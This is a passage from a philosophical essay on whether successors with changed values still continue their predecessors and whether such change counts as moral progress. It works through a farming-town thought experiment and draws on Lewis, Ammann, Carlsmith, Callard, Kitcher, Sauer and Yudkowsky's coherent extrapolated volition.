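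Another experiment, by Brian Earp, Stephen Latham and Tobia, points the other way. It described a woman called Robin, who signs a directive refusing resuscitation and later develops dementia. As Knobe explains, participants were no less willing to have doctors follow the directive when she had lost her good traits to the illness than when she had lost her bad ones. When people say that someone is no longer herself, they do not seem to mean that doctors can disregard a directive she signed earlier.

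Starmans and Bloom are probably right about numerical identity. Their objection is weaker if the question is whether someone's successor continues him, since a successor can do that without being numerically the same person. A relative who says the man she loved is gone may well mean that what mattered about him has not survived.

### "Still us"

The last generation of the farming town could say that it is obviously still the founders' town, because freeing the debtors only brought out a kindness that was there from the start. The experiments suggest why this would seem obvious. People tend to treat what they think is good in a thing as its essence, so a generation that thinks debtors' prisons are wrong would see the reform as the town becoming more itself. A visiting founder who approved of the jail could reason the same way and conclude that his town was gone. Both could reach their conclusions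 without knowing anything about the ten generations between them.

This makes the heirs' defence circular. They count the reform as the founders' own progress because the town is still the same town, but it seems the same to them partly because they already count the reform as progress.

Tobia leaves open whether the direction of a change, for better or worse, really bears on personal identity. If it does not, people's judgements respond to something irrelevant and are a poor guide to continuity. If it does, we have to decide whether successors are morally better before we can establish that they continue their predecessors, so the continuity can't help show that they are better. Either way, the feeling that morally better successors are "still us" is not independent evidence of continuity or of progress.

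The feeling may still have some value as evidence, because approval explains only part of it. In the study of liberals and conservatives, the correlation between politics and judgements of identity was about 0.25 in each direction, so politics accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Judgements that go against the judge's own preferences deserve more weight. If a Unitarian in Plymouth is glad that her congregation gave up the Trinity but still thinks that the Pilgrims' church ended with that change, her approval can't be the source of her opinion.

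All these results concern what people believe about identity, and a widespread belief can be wrong. Two of the three philosophers who proposed the purpose-based account think any judgement based on such purposes is superstition and should be ignored in metaphysics. The experiments also provide little evidence about how the cause of a character change affects people's judgements. Phineas changes because an iron rod injures him, so his story can't show how people would judge a man who stopped being cruel through his own reasoning.

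The experiments also don't test small steps. Gage changes in an afternoon. Four of the five stories about organizations run over several years, but participants learned only the situation at the start and at the end. Researchers would have to show participants every stage to find out whether people judge ten small changes differently from one large one. Hume expected gradual change to seem smaller than it is. If he was right, heirs who approved of every step would feel that they continue the founders both because they approved and because the change was gradual. They could feel this even if nothing the founders cared about had survived.

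## Legitimate and illegitimate value change

Premise 4 of the argument from small steps is that each generation changed its values in an acceptable way. People can bully someone into a good opinion or honestly argue them into a bad one, so whether a change came about acceptably seems to be a separate question from whether the result is good. A defender of the premise needs the two questions to be separate, and needs a way to tell acceptable processes from unacceptable ones.

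### Two people who come to love jazz

The researcher Nora Ammann defends both ideas in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts on how AI systems might alter what people value. In one of her examples, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and ends up loving jazz as much as the friend who first took him. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but after joining a cult that venerates it and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members feel the same way.

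Loving jazz is harmless, so whatever is wrong in Elsa's case must lie in how she came to love it. Ammann calls a value change legitimate or illegitimate according to the process behind it, much as political philosophers can call a government legitimate without liking its policies. She also looks at the process because when someone's values change, the standards they would use to judge the change do too, and it is unclear whether the old or new standards should decide.

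Ammann's criterion is self-determination, which depends on how far the person directs the process and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have quit at any point. Elsa may have gone to her first meetings freely, but the cult then exploited weaknesses she could not guard against. Ammann also describes Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommendation system keeps offering videos about it. Nobody coerces Finley, but Finley never set out to like jazz, and such systems can encourage compulsive viewing. Ammann places this case between the other two. She offers self-determination as a starting point for a theory and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

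### Choosing what one cannot yet value

The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience suggests that the criterion would rule out too much if it also required people to know and approve of their new values in advance. *Transformative Experience*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, illustrates part of the problem with durian, a fruit people have to try before they can know what it tastes like or whether they will like it. People also can't know what having a child is like until they have one, and becoming a parent changes what they care about.

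On the standard theory, a rational person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. As 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) explains, this requires knowing how much one will value the outcome. Even if a person could predict that correctly, her present and later values might conflict. Suppose a woman now rates life without children at 60 and motherhood at 30, but would rate them at 40 and 90 if she became a mother. She should stay childless according to her present values, but have the child according to her later ones. Paul, in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that it is not rational to decide whether to have a child based on what one imagines it would be like. She suggests that people can instead choose such an experience because they want to discover what it is like and who they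 will become.

In *Transformative Choices*, Chang doubts that Paul's cases pose a problem for the standard theory, and distinguishes them from choices that transform a person through the act of choosing. A woman who commits herself to a future child has already changed in one respect, whatever motherhood turns out to be like. On either view, someone can take charge of a change without knowing exactly what she will value afterward.

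In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes how people work towards new values. An aspirant has a vague sense that something is valuable and tries to see why. For example, a student in a music class might promise herself chocolate if she stays awake through a symphony. She knows that chocolate is a poor reason to listen, but she expects to find a better one in the music. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value the person can't yet fully grasp. According to a review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, most philosophers have treated a change of values as something that merely happens to a person, while Callard thinks a person can bring it about.

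A cult can exploit this account, because its leader can also tell a recruit that she will understand later. But Daniel could check his progress in a way that Elsa could not. After a few weeks he could tell whether he was hearing more in the music than before, and stop if he wasn't. Elsa's drugs would have made her feel that she was making progress whether or not there was anything in jazz to appreciate.

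### The same values with different histories

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a case in which two people end up with the same values. Ann is a philosopher who loves her work and spends twelve hours a day on it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers who secretly erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and with the same enthusiasm.

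Some philosophers think only a person's present state matters. Harry Frankfurt held that if someone identifies wholeheartedly with her desires, how she came to have them is irrelevant. On that view, Beth is now as autonomous as Ann. Mele disagrees, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life, and examining her present attitudes would not reveal this. If he is right, an heir's approval of her own values is poor evidence that she came by them legitimately, since Beth would approve of hers too.

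Ann did not choose everything that shaped her either. Perhaps her parents praised her whenever she finished a book. But as she grew up, she could weigh what they had taught her, and the brainwashers gave Beth no such chance. They also destroyed values she had already considered and endorsed. Beth might still come to own her new values if she discovered what the dean had done and spent years questioning her devotion to work, while still able to give it up. Her reasons for keeping it could then be her own, although the dean would still have wronged her.

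The same could happen in a town. If an outside governor forced the grandchildren to free their debtors, their descendants could still debate the matter and legitimately decide to keep the jail closed, even though the first change was illegitimate.

### Reform and conditioning

Teachers who pass values to the next generation shape people who start with few of their own. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis (1944) considered what makes this acceptable. He believed civilizations share a basic morality, which he called the Tao, a Chinese word for "the Way". It includes justice, good faith, and duties to parents and posterity. Lewis thought people could no more invent a new basic value than a new primary colour. A radical who attacks traditional duties for the sake of posterity relies on one of those duties to discredit the rest, and Lewis asked what entitles the radical to keep that one.

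Lewis still allows reform from within. A legitimate reformer shows that a rule conflicts with one its defenders consider more fundamental, or that it fails to express the judgement behind it. His example is the step from Confucius's maxim against doing to others what you would not like them to do to you to the Christian command to do as you would be done by. Anyone who accepted the old maxim could see the new one as an extension of it, even if he thought it went too far. By contrast, Lewis thinks nobody could accept Nietzsche's ethics without first rejecting traditional morality as a mistake.

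The farming town's grandchildren pass this test because they based their argument against the debtors' jail on the founders' own wish to see debts paid. The test helps less when people disagree about which rule is fundamental, a problem it shares with Newman's and MacIntyre's accounts. For example, a father who chose his daughter's husband could say that obedience to parents is as basic as anything in the Tao.

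Lewis's test can also give a different result from Ammann's. A man who reads Nietzsche for a year and freely gives up pity fails Lewis's test but passes Ammann's. A preacher who forges a passage of scripture to free slaves may appeal to the right principles, but he has deceived his congregation. Lewis asks how the new values relate to the old, so his test depends partly on their content. This makes it less useful for premise 4, though he says more than Ammann about sincerity.

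Lewis contrasts a Roman father who told his son that it was sweet and fitting to die for his country, and believed it himself, with a modern teacher who considers the feeling an illusion but finds it useful for young men to have. The father initiates his son into something that binds them both, as grown birds teach young ones to fly, while the teacher conditions his pupils, as a poultry-keeper raises birds for purposes they know nothing about.

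Lewis then imagines a generation that can use selective breeding and a perfected psychology to give its descendants whatever values it likes. Each generation normally resists its predecessors and influences its successors, but this one's successors would be unable to resist. They might have wonderful machines, but their predecessors would have already decided how they would use them. Even within the dominant generation, a few hundred "Conditioners" would choose for everyone. Lewis also doubts that they could have good grounds for their choice. They know how to produce a sense of duty, so they can't appeal to duty in deciding whether to produce it. Since they would be choosing every such standard, they would have only their own impulses to guide them.

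### What survives of Lewis's argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* because he thinks advanced AI might put some people in the Conditioners' position. He complains that Lewis doesn't make clear whether the argument is about a world with or without objective moral facts.

Carlsmith thinks much of Lewis's worry is sound if there are moral facts. The Conditioners might get those facts wrong and pass on something hollow or grotesque. Even if they happened to choose well, they would be imposing their own preferences, whereas someone who believed in moral facts could see herself as helping her heirs recognize a standard that also bound her. But as Carlsmith points out, even a true morality need not permit anyone to pin people down and rewire their brains until they accept it.

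Lewis's conclusion that shaping future values must be tyranny if there are no moral facts is too broad, because it would condemn every father who teaches his son anything about courage. The threat of tyranny also doesn't show that there are moral facts, since an alarming conclusion can be true. Carlsmith also denies that the Conditioners would have no basis for choosing. If someone asked them whether to make their descendants love cruelty, they could refuse because they love joy and do not want a cruel world. They would be using their present values to decide whether to pass those values on, but he sees no confusion in that.

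If two people disagree about what matters most and no facts can settle the dispute, it is still hard to say how persuading someone differs from conditioning them. Carlsmith's answer relies on norms that people already have. Under these norms, it matters whether someone consents, understands what they are getting into and is free to leave, as does how others try to change their views. Carlsmith is happy for people to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons. These distinctions don't depend on moral facts, and they are close to Ammann's criterion.

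Carlsmith's other main objection is that Lewis confuses creating a person with altering one. Suppose someone can create either Alice, who wants only to make paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy and will be glad to be alive. Choosing to create Bob is different from breaking into the house of an existing Alice and rewiring her as she sleeps. Bob is not a slave either, because he will choose joy out of love for it, as his creator foresaw, and nobody is threatening him. If readers learned that a powerful being had created them because they would pursue their current goals, Carlsmith argues, they would be as free to quit their jobs as they were before.

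This is a good reply to the charge that chosen values are a form of slavery, but as Carlsmith recognizes, it does less to show that the choice is innocent. He imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. The dictator alters nobody's mind, and none of the copies complains. Children also don't fit neatly on either side of the distinction, because they exist before they have settled values. Carlsmith describes a young child as partly clay, so a parent can't simply find out what the child already values and respect it.

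### Keeping heirs from changing

Lewis's Conditioners use their power to change people's values, but a generation could also use such power to keep values from changing. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change. Parents and rulers can also do both wrongs.

Suppose the farming town's founders had found a way to ensure that none of their descendants could seriously doubt the ten convictions. They would not have needed to threaten anyone, since each child would have grown up believing. After 250 years the town would still hold all ten convictions, and debtors would still be dying in jail. The founders would have taken from all their descendants the means of finding a mistake, even though they could say they had never changed a doubter's mind.

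Past parents could not do this reliably, because children met strangers and left home, and the old died. Lewis was grateful for the "beneficent obstinacy" of real mothers, nurses and children, which had defeated earlier planners. A ruler who controlled every book and conversation and never grew old would not face the same resistance. Even a ruler who wanted to preserve Lewis's Tao would damage it this way, because nobody would be left who could extend an old maxim, as Christians extended one from Confucius.

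Most people today would like their descendants never to bring back slavery, but their certainty is a poor reason to make it unthinkable, because the founders were just as certain about debtors' prisons. Ammann draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable and should leave themselves room to change their minds. A weaker protection, such as a constitution that forbids slavery, can leave people free to argue against the ban. They can then hear why the ban exists, whereas people unable even to consider slavery might keep the rule without understanding it.

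People can close off further value change without intending to. Ammann adapts the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's work on what happens when people put their values into simple, explicit measures. A school that judges its pupils by their grade averages directs everyone's attention to what grades measure. If teachers stop noticing curiosity because no grade records it, they may also stop noticing that the school has lost something. They would still be free to change the measure, but they would have less reason to think of doing so.

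### Hard cases for self-determination

Self-determination has two parts, directing a change and being able to stop it, and they do not always go together.

| Case | Does the person direct the change? | Can the person stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A man takes a drug that reduces his craving for alcohol | Yes | Yes, as long as he can still want to |
| A girl of six learns from her parents to share | Hardly at all | Not until she is older |
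| A town votes to take a treatment that will make everyone permanently kinder | The voters do, if they are unanimous | No |
| Someone secretly puts the same treatment in the town's water | No | No |

The man who takes the drug is not aspiring in Callard's sense, because the drug acts on him without helping him see anything new. His choice can still be self-determined, because he knows what he wants from the drug and can stop taking it to compare his life with and without it. A drug that also made him indifferent to his old concerns would be more worrying. Being able to stop would be of little use if, like Gandhi after several of his pills, he no longer had any reason to. A fair safeguard might be an agreed break from the drug, after which he decides again, with a friend who knew him before to help him compare.

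For childhood education, the criterion has to be whether the teaching leaves the child able to examine it when she is older. A six-year-old can't direct her own upbringing, and parents who waited for her consent before teaching her kindness would leave the job to chance and to other people. Lewis adds that children need trained feelings before they can reason well about ethics. A useful check is whether the parents could one day tell her exactly what they did and why. Lewis's Roman father could tell his son, but a father who praised a soldier's death only because he wanted other people to be safe would have to hope that his son never asked. Sincere parents can fail in other ways, though. The founders of the sealed town would gladly have explained everything to their children, but the children would have been unable to evaluate the explanation.

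The kindness treatment is the hardest case. Suppose everyone in the town would have welcomed it beforehand and everyone is glad of it afterwards. Their later gladness proves little, for the same reason that Beth's does. Their earlier attitude counts for more, but a town that would have agreed still differs from one that was able to discuss the treatment and did agree. Whoever treated the water made a decision that belonged to the residents, even if he guessed their answer correctly.

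The unanimous vote is more defensible, although nobody can reverse the result. Irreversibility alone does not make a change illegitimate, since people can legitimately become parents and surgeons can legitimately begin operations they cannot safely interrupt. We should treat the chance to turn back as one safeguard among others, and demand more reflection beforehand when it is missing. The voters would also be deciding for children too young to vote, which is a reason to try a temporary treatment first.

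Some illegitimate changes may be justified. Carlsmith imagines a Nazi who is about to kill five children, and a bystander whose only weapon is a dart that would permanently make the Nazi kind. The Nazi would never consent to this. Carlsmith thinks the bystander may shoot, and that the dart would be better than a bullet. The murder the Nazi is about to commit justifies using the dart. A difference in values alone would not, so nobody may use it on a neighbour who spends her days peacefully stacking paperclips.

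### Bad results and shifting standards

A legitimate process can still produce terrible values. A woman might suspect that a nationalist movement has something noble in it and explore it as Daniel explored jazz. She reads widely, attends meetings, argues with her friends and is free to leave at any time. After two years she despises her neighbours. If she directed every step, Ammann's criterion gives no reason to call the change illegitimate.

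The best reply is that legitimacy isn't meant to guarantee a good result. Voters can elect a bad government in a fair election, but fair elections are still worth having, partly because voters can remove that government at the next one. Similarly, the woman who can still listen and reconsider has some chance of reversing a bad change in her values. But if this reply is right, premise 4 alone cannot establish moral progress. If every generation in the farming town changed its mind freely, the founders could not rightly complain that someone had manipulated their heirs, but the heirs would still have to show that their values were better.

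The standards of legitimacy can also change between generations. When the founders' children gave other residents the vote, only church members could take part in the decision. This was proper by the founders' standards, but the last generation considers a vote illegitimate if it excludes many of the people it affects. So they seem to owe their own right to vote to a process they would call illegitimate.

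A series of rule changes is not legitimate just because each one was acceptable under the rules in force at the time. That standard would let a town vote away its safeguards one by one. In one generation the council might stop publishing its reasons, and in another it might forbid meetings. Each council could follow the rules it had inherited, and by the end nobody would be able to object.

A better answer is to judge each step by how it affects people's ability to challenge the next one. The vote that admitted other residents left more people able to object at the following meeting, including to that vote itself. Forbidding meetings has the opposite effect, even if the council follows proper procedure in deciding on it. Founders and heirs could both apply this test without first agreeing on who ought to vote.

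The test assumes that people should be able to challenge what they inherit, so it is not neutral. A founder who believed that God had settled the ten convictions might see no value in that, and might think the town went wrong when it let people reopen the question. Carlsmith would say that people have to judge from the values they hold because they have no others to judge from, but the founder can say the same. However, the founder belonged to a congregation that had broken with an older church, and if his forebears had accepted his view, the congregation would never have been free to found the town.

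## Moral progress and the standard it needs

Premise 5 of the argument from small steps is that each change was an improvement by a standard that applies to the whole series. This premise needs its own defence, because a legitimate process does not guarantee better values. The conclusion is also that the improvements are the founders' own progress. So the same thing must be improving throughout the series, and it must be judged by the same standard, even as the values change.

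### Progress of what?

Albersmeier (2022), in *The Concept of Moral Progress*, assumes that progress is a process with a direction and that something persists through it. Albersmeier therefore rejects the philosopher Ruth Macklin's suggestion that one society can be "more morally progressed" than another that exists at the same time, for example if it tolerates less suffering. Albersmeier argues that this only makes the first society better, and that to speak of progress we would have to show that each society had changed and then compare the changes.

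Rønnow-Rasmussen (2016), in *On Locating Value in Making Moral Progress*, marks the same difference by writing (*p*, *X*) > (*p*, *Y*) when *p* has made progress over a period *X* compared with its own starting point *Y*, and (*p*, *X*) > (*q*, *X*) when *p* has made more progress than *q* over the same period. If *p* has progressed overall in the first sense, it is morally better than it was, but *p* can make more progress than *q* without being better than *q*. For example, a town that rises from 2 to 5 on an imaginary ten-point scale has made more progress than a neighbour that rises from 7 to 8, but the neighbour is still better.

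Not every change for the better is progress either. When Rønnow-Rasmussen's favourite team scores, things have improved for him, but he would not call the goal progress. He suggests that correcting an error may be the minimal case of progress. In his example, someone secretly alters the brain of a racist called Geert, who then sincerely renounces his old views and actions. Some people would deny that Geert has made progress, because he did nothing to bring the change about. Rønnow-Rasmussen answers that at least the world has progressed without bringing the change about, so he sees no reason to deny that Geert has too.

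Albersmeier also thinks Geert has made moral progress, but she regards talk of the world's progress as a metaphor. The world cannot hold or give up a racist belief, and is only where Geert does so. If the world counted, the requirement that something persist would be trivial, since the world persists through nearly everything.

A country can make moral progress without any of its people becoming better. Sweden passed a eugenic law in 1934 and formally abolished it only in 1976, after the forced sterilization of about 21,000 people, most of them women. Rønnow-Rasmussen expects some Swedes had become better people by then, but thinks Sweden made progress by giving up the law whether or not they had.

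Albersmeier allows something similar when a population changes through births. Suppose a mutation that makes people more sensitive to the suffering of others spreads. A woman born with it is better than her grandmother, but she has not progressed, because she was always like that. The community may still have progressed, if it plausibly remains the same community as new members are born into it. Jamieson (2002), in *Is There Progress in Morality?*, warns that a world does not progress merely by gaining one more slightly happy person, and concludes that we cannot "breed our way to moral progress". But adding people is different from changing how the members of a community treat each other.

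### Kinder strangers

Suppose again that a plague empties the farming town and kinder people from elsewhere move into the houses. They bring their own laws and never learn anything about the founders. Nobody has changed for the better, because the old residents died with their values and the new ones were kind before they arrived. The two groups also lack the link of descent or teaching that connects the ancestors and descendants whom Albersmeier treats as sharing one moral project. By her analysis, the new residents are better than the old, but there has been no progress. It is also hard to find the kind of correction Rønnow-Rasmussen describes, since everyone who held the mistaken views died without giving them up.

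In another version, the strangers find the town's charter, decide to live under it, and repeal the article on debtors. By Rønnow-Rasmussen's reasoning about Sweden, the town has made progress in that respect because its law persisted and improved, even though no founder or stranger has changed their mind about debt.

For many purposes the first version is just as good. A traveller who owed money would be equally safe in either town. Albersmeier mentions that the inscription on William Wilberforce's statue in Westminster Abbey honours him for removing from England "the guilt of the African slave trade". She thinks the emphasis is misplaced, because what mattered was the end of suffering and injustice, not England's moral standing. Similarly, founders who came to care about debtors should care more that men stop dying in the jail than that the town gets credit for it. But the argument from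 small steps is also meant to show that the town deserves credit, and a better later state is not enough to show that.

### Progress towards moral facts

Moral realists hold that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. For them, moral progress is movement towards those facts, which provide the same standard for every generation.

Sauer's *Moral Teleology* discusses a leading argument of this kind by the philosopher Michael Huemer. Over the past three centuries or so, slavery and torture have declined in much of the world and democracy has spread. Huemer thinks these changes all move toward what he calls liberalism, which combines respect for the equality and dignity of persons with opposition to gratuitous coercion. Biological evolution is too slow to explain such recent changes, so he proposes another mechanism. In his account, everyone starts out with biases, such as a preference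 for their own group. At any time a few people are less biased than the rest, or quicker to see that a bias is arbitrary. They tend to become leaders, scholars and preachers, and others follow them. As biases fall away, people's moral beliefs come closer to the truth.

Sauer objects that this does not explain the timing. People have always been able to reason, and influential people argued against bias long before 1700. He thinks cultural evolution, in which customs and institutions spread by learning and imitation, explains the change better. He favours Joseph Henrich's account, in which the medieval Church's rules on marriage and the family broke up close-knit kin groups, and this gradually made people readier to cooperate with strangers. Henrich can explain all of this without mentioning moral facts. A realist can reply that the price of telescopes might explain when people first saw Jupiter's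 moons without casting doubt on the moons' existence. That is true, but astronomers have other evidence for the moons. If Henrich's explanation is right, the realist also needs evidence for moral facts other than the spread of liberal values.

Jamieson gives "a qualified affirmative answer" to the question of whether there is moral progress, and his case does not seem to rest on moral facts. On what he calls the naive conception, there is progress when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one, or when right acts become more common. This does not require a complete ranking of all possible societies, since someone may know that one society is better than another without knowing how either compares with a third. Jamieson also doubts that a brief improvement would count as progress if it was a necessary step towards a disaster.

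An incomplete ranking is useful for thinking about successors with unfamiliar values. One of the founders' children could see that the town was better for letting other residents vote, but not know whether it would be better still if nobody owned anything and every household raised every child. A realist would add that there may be a fact of the matter anyway. If there is, the strangeness of a successor's values is not evidence against them, because the successor may have noticed something we missed. It may also have gone wrong. Comparing its values with ours would not show which had happened, so we would have to look at how it came to hold them, for example whether it had lost old biases or picked up new ones.

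### Solving problems without a final goal

A doctor can cure an infection without knowing what perfect health would be, and the philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks of moral progress in a similar way. Rønnow-Rasmussen makes the logical point that a country improves when it stops discriminating against Roma people, and that someone can say so without believing that the country is approaching an ideal.

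In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Kitcher treats morality as a remedy for failures of altruism. Our ancestors cared enough about one another to live in groups, but not enough to avoid constant quarrels, harsh punishments and long efforts to make peace. Rules that reduced these failures let people cooperate more and get more of what they wanted. A society progresses when its rules do this better than before. Kitcher prefers to judge progress locally, by comparing how well two sets of rules do the same job, because societies whose rules have different jobs are much harder to compare. The grandchildren in the farming town fit his account well, since closing the jail served the founders' own aim of getting debts paid.

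The account works less well for those who cannot cause trouble. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell object that it cannot explain why giving moral standing to young infants, severely disabled people and animals was progress, since they have little to offer as partners in cooperation and cannot threaten to withdraw. Sauer's partial reply is that parents usually care enough about a disabled child to campaign for it, which gives the society a conflict to settle. That reply does not cover animals, a child whom nobody loves, or the travellers in the town that slowly stopped feeding strangers. The town's residents never quarrelled about the change, and anyone who went hungry had left by morning, so there was no conflict to settle.

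The philosopher Amanda Roth counts any disharmony between people's beliefs, values and experience as a problem. She adds that a solution must not create worse problems, and that people's background values help determine what counts as a solution. Sauer doubts that every case of progress solves a problem, even in this broad sense, and takes an example from Kitcher. Under one ancient form of retaliation, a man whose daughter had been raped gained the right to rape the rapist's daughter. Later law punished only the rapist. Sauer cannot see what problem this change solved, other than that the old rule was wrong. The rapist's daughter certainly had a problem, but we can count it only if we already think that her suffering matters, and people who accepted the old rule did not think so.

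On this approach, we can judge unfamiliar successors only one problem at a time. If they have ended a kind of famine we also suffered from, we can call that progress without understanding much else about them. But if they face difficulties we never had, and no longer have any of ours, we have nothing to compare.

### Institutions that accumulate improvements

Sauer also rejects moral facts and a final goal, but he is more confident than Kitcher about where history is heading. He argues that social change is biased towards moral improvement. New norms arise from many sources, including scientific discoveries, protest movements, new technology and the growth of groups. People copy some of them and drop others, and institutions preserve the ones that work, so each generation does not have to start again.

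Moral progress can happen without individuals becoming better. A journal that hides authors' names from its reviewers reduces the effect of prejudice, even if the reviewers are as prejudiced as ever. People also don't need to understand their institutions. Merchants keep a market working by following simple rules, such as not lying to customers, and few of them think about how markets allocate goods.

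Buchanan and Powell put more weight on inclusion, the extension of moral standing to people and animals whom earlier moralities left out. Their list of kinds of progress also includes better moral concepts and a better understanding of the virtues, and they expect people to revise the list, since the idea of progress can itself improve. Sauer treats inclusion as one type of progress among many, and often a by-product of other changes.

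They also disagree about how an improvement must come about to count as moral progress. Buchanan and Powell imagine that a natural change in the environment wipes out many infectious diseases. They would welcome this but not call it moral progress, because nobody exercised any moral capacity. Sauer prefers a wider concept and is willing to include the fall in deaths by lightning. An American's chance of dying this way is thirty-seven times lower than at the start of the twentieth century, thanks to better forecasting, medicine and electrical systems. The narrower concept is more useful for judging changes in values, because a town could put up lightning rods and still treat its debtors as cruelly as before.

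Without moral facts, it is not obvious why norms should improve as they accumulate. Institutions can also preserve cruel norms, and lawyers in a slave society might spend generations refining the rules for recovering runaways. Sauer answers that people can rely on the norms and values they already have, as a driver at night can complete a journey with headlights that show only a short stretch of road. He also argues that people everywhere share more of these values than their disagreements suggest. He cites the anthropologist Oliver Curry, whose team searched ethnographic records of 60 societies to see how people morally judged seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping relatives, returning favours and dividing things fairly. Sauer concludes that people everywhere consider these kinds of cooperation good.

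Such values could serve as a standard for every human generation, but they leave many moral questions unsettled. The founders of the farming town and their grandchildren all thought that people should punish cheats, but they disagreed about whether a man who could not pay was a cheat. The evidence also comes from a single species. Successors who felt no pain and had no relatives might share none of these values, and then Sauer's account would give us no way to tell whether their institutions were better than ours or only more durable.

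### What the founders would have wanted

A standard can also start from the earlier party's own wishes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what goal people should give to an extremely powerful AI. He proposed, roughly, that the AI be guided by what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It would act on these wishes only where they agreed. He did not want the AI's programmers to fix their present values in it, because that would leave no room for moral growth.

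In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man choosing between two boxes asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so someone who knows this and wants to give him what he is after will hand him box B. Similarly, a town founder might support the debtors' jail because she believes most debtors are hiding money. If she would change her mind on learning that hardly any of them are, heirs who close the jail are doing what she would have wanted, even though she spent her life defending it.

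But what she would want may depend on the order in which she learns things. Suppose she considers one case at a time, draws the conclusion that seems right, and interprets later cases to fit it. She first hears about eleven men who died in their cells, and concludes that nobody may inflict such suffering over money. Then she meets a widow who lost her farm because a borrower did not repay her, and proposes a relief fund for creditors. If she had met the widow first, she might have concluded that a borrower accepts the risk of jail when he promises to repay, and the deaths would only have persuaded her that the jail needed a doctor. Either way, she ends up with the same information, makes no logical mistake and is satisfied with her conclusion.

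Yudkowsky's requirement of agreement suggests the reply that we should count only the conclusions the founder would reach in every order. But ten cases can come in 3,628,800 orders, and she may reach very few conclusions in all of them. Treating one order as correct would require a standard that does not come from her wishes. Also, the person who emerges from a thousand years of study might be no more closely connected to the founder than Greta Garbo, late in the Combined Spectrum, is to Parfit, and it is not clear why the founder should defer to that person.

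On this approach, successors' values can count as an improvement however strange they look to us, as long as we would come to share them if we learned and reflected enough. If we would not, their values are no improvement by our standard, even if the successors would still endorse them after any amount of reflection.

### Correcting the founders or changing the subject

On each of these accounts, we can say the heirs corrected the founders only if both were talking about the same thing. The English word "nice" once meant foolish. A modern speaker who calls a clever woman nice does not contradict a medieval one who said no clever woman was nice. Perhaps the meaning of "just" changed in a similar way in the farming town. If so, the founders applied it to whatever kept people to their obligations, their heirs apply it to whatever leaves people free, and the two have never really disagreed.

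In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a relevant thought experiment by adapting one of Hilary Putnam's. Putnam imagined a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers, which its inhabitants call "water", is a compound other than H₂O. Most philosophers agree with him that the inhabitants' word refers to that compound, so a visitor from Earth who says "water is H₂O" does not contradict them.

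Some moral realists had proposed that "good" works like "water" and refers to whatever property regulates people's use of the word. Horgan and Timmons tested this proposal by imagining Moral Twin Earth. On Earth, the property that regulates the use of "good" concerns the consequences of actions. On Moral Twin Earth, it concerns duties that hold whatever the consequences. People on both planets use the word to decide what to do and to praise or criticize one another. If "good" worked like "water", the two peoples would be talking about different things. But when a visitor from Earth says that it would be good to break a promise to save a life, and her hosts deny it, they seem to disagree. Horgan and Timmons conclude that what regulates the use of a moral word does not fix its meaning.

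Janice Dowell has objected that our intuitions about words in a language nobody speaks are poor evidence about meaning. The farming town provides better evidence because its generations spoke one language and argued in it. When a daughter told her father that he had no right to choose her husband, both knew that they disagreed. This shows that neighbouring generations were talking about the same subject. They also shared nine convictions out of ten, but neither fact shows that the first and last generations were talking about the same subject.

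Sally Haslanger, who works on how people should revise their concepts, suggests looking at what a concept is for. For example, a school may define "parents" by birth but in practice invite whoever looks after the child to a parents' meeting. Defining the word by care would then be closer to what the school was concerned with all along. If the founders and their heirs both used "just" to settle what people may demand of one another, by this test they were discussing the same subject, however much their answers differed.

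In *Fixing Language* (2018), Herman Cappelen doubts that a shared purpose keeps a topic the same. He argues that topics are coarser than meanings, so people can say the same thing with words that apply to slightly different things. Suppose a founder and her great-granddaughter both said that a just town looks after its orphans. Anyone would say they agreed, even though they would have listed different towns as just. Cappelen thinks enough change in meaning will eventually change the topic, but he gives no general rule for when.

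Haslanger's approach leaves more room for disagreement with very unfamiliar successors, since they need only use their words for a purpose similar to ours. But the two peoples in the thought experiment share a subject and give opposite answers, and neither the shared subject nor the way they use "good" settles which answer is better.

Constitutivists such as Korsgaard try to supply more by arguing that certain standards follow from being an agent at all, much as anyone who builds a house is committed to its giving shelter. If they are right, the same standards apply to us and to every successor that acts for reasons, however odd its other values. Klenk and van de Poel argue that constitutivism does not explain value change and disagreement well. We can see the difficulty by asking how much the standards require. If they are demanding enough to rule out debtors' prisons, the founders were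 already committed to closing theirs, and it is puzzling that so many thoughtful agents sincerely approved of such places. If the standards are so weak that every agent meets them, the founders and their heirs met them equally, so the standards can't explain the change or show that it was for the better. A constitutivist can reply that people often overlook their commitments, but then something else has to explain why they noticed them when they did. Sauer raised the same objection to Huemer.

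### Whose progress is it?

If there are moral facts, the heirs who closed the jail discovered something that was already true in the founders' time. That would make the closure an improvement for the whole series, but it wouldn't be enough to make it the founders' own progress, because kinder strangers could have discovered the same fact independently. The founders have a claim to the discovery only if their heirs made it by continuing a discussion the founders began.

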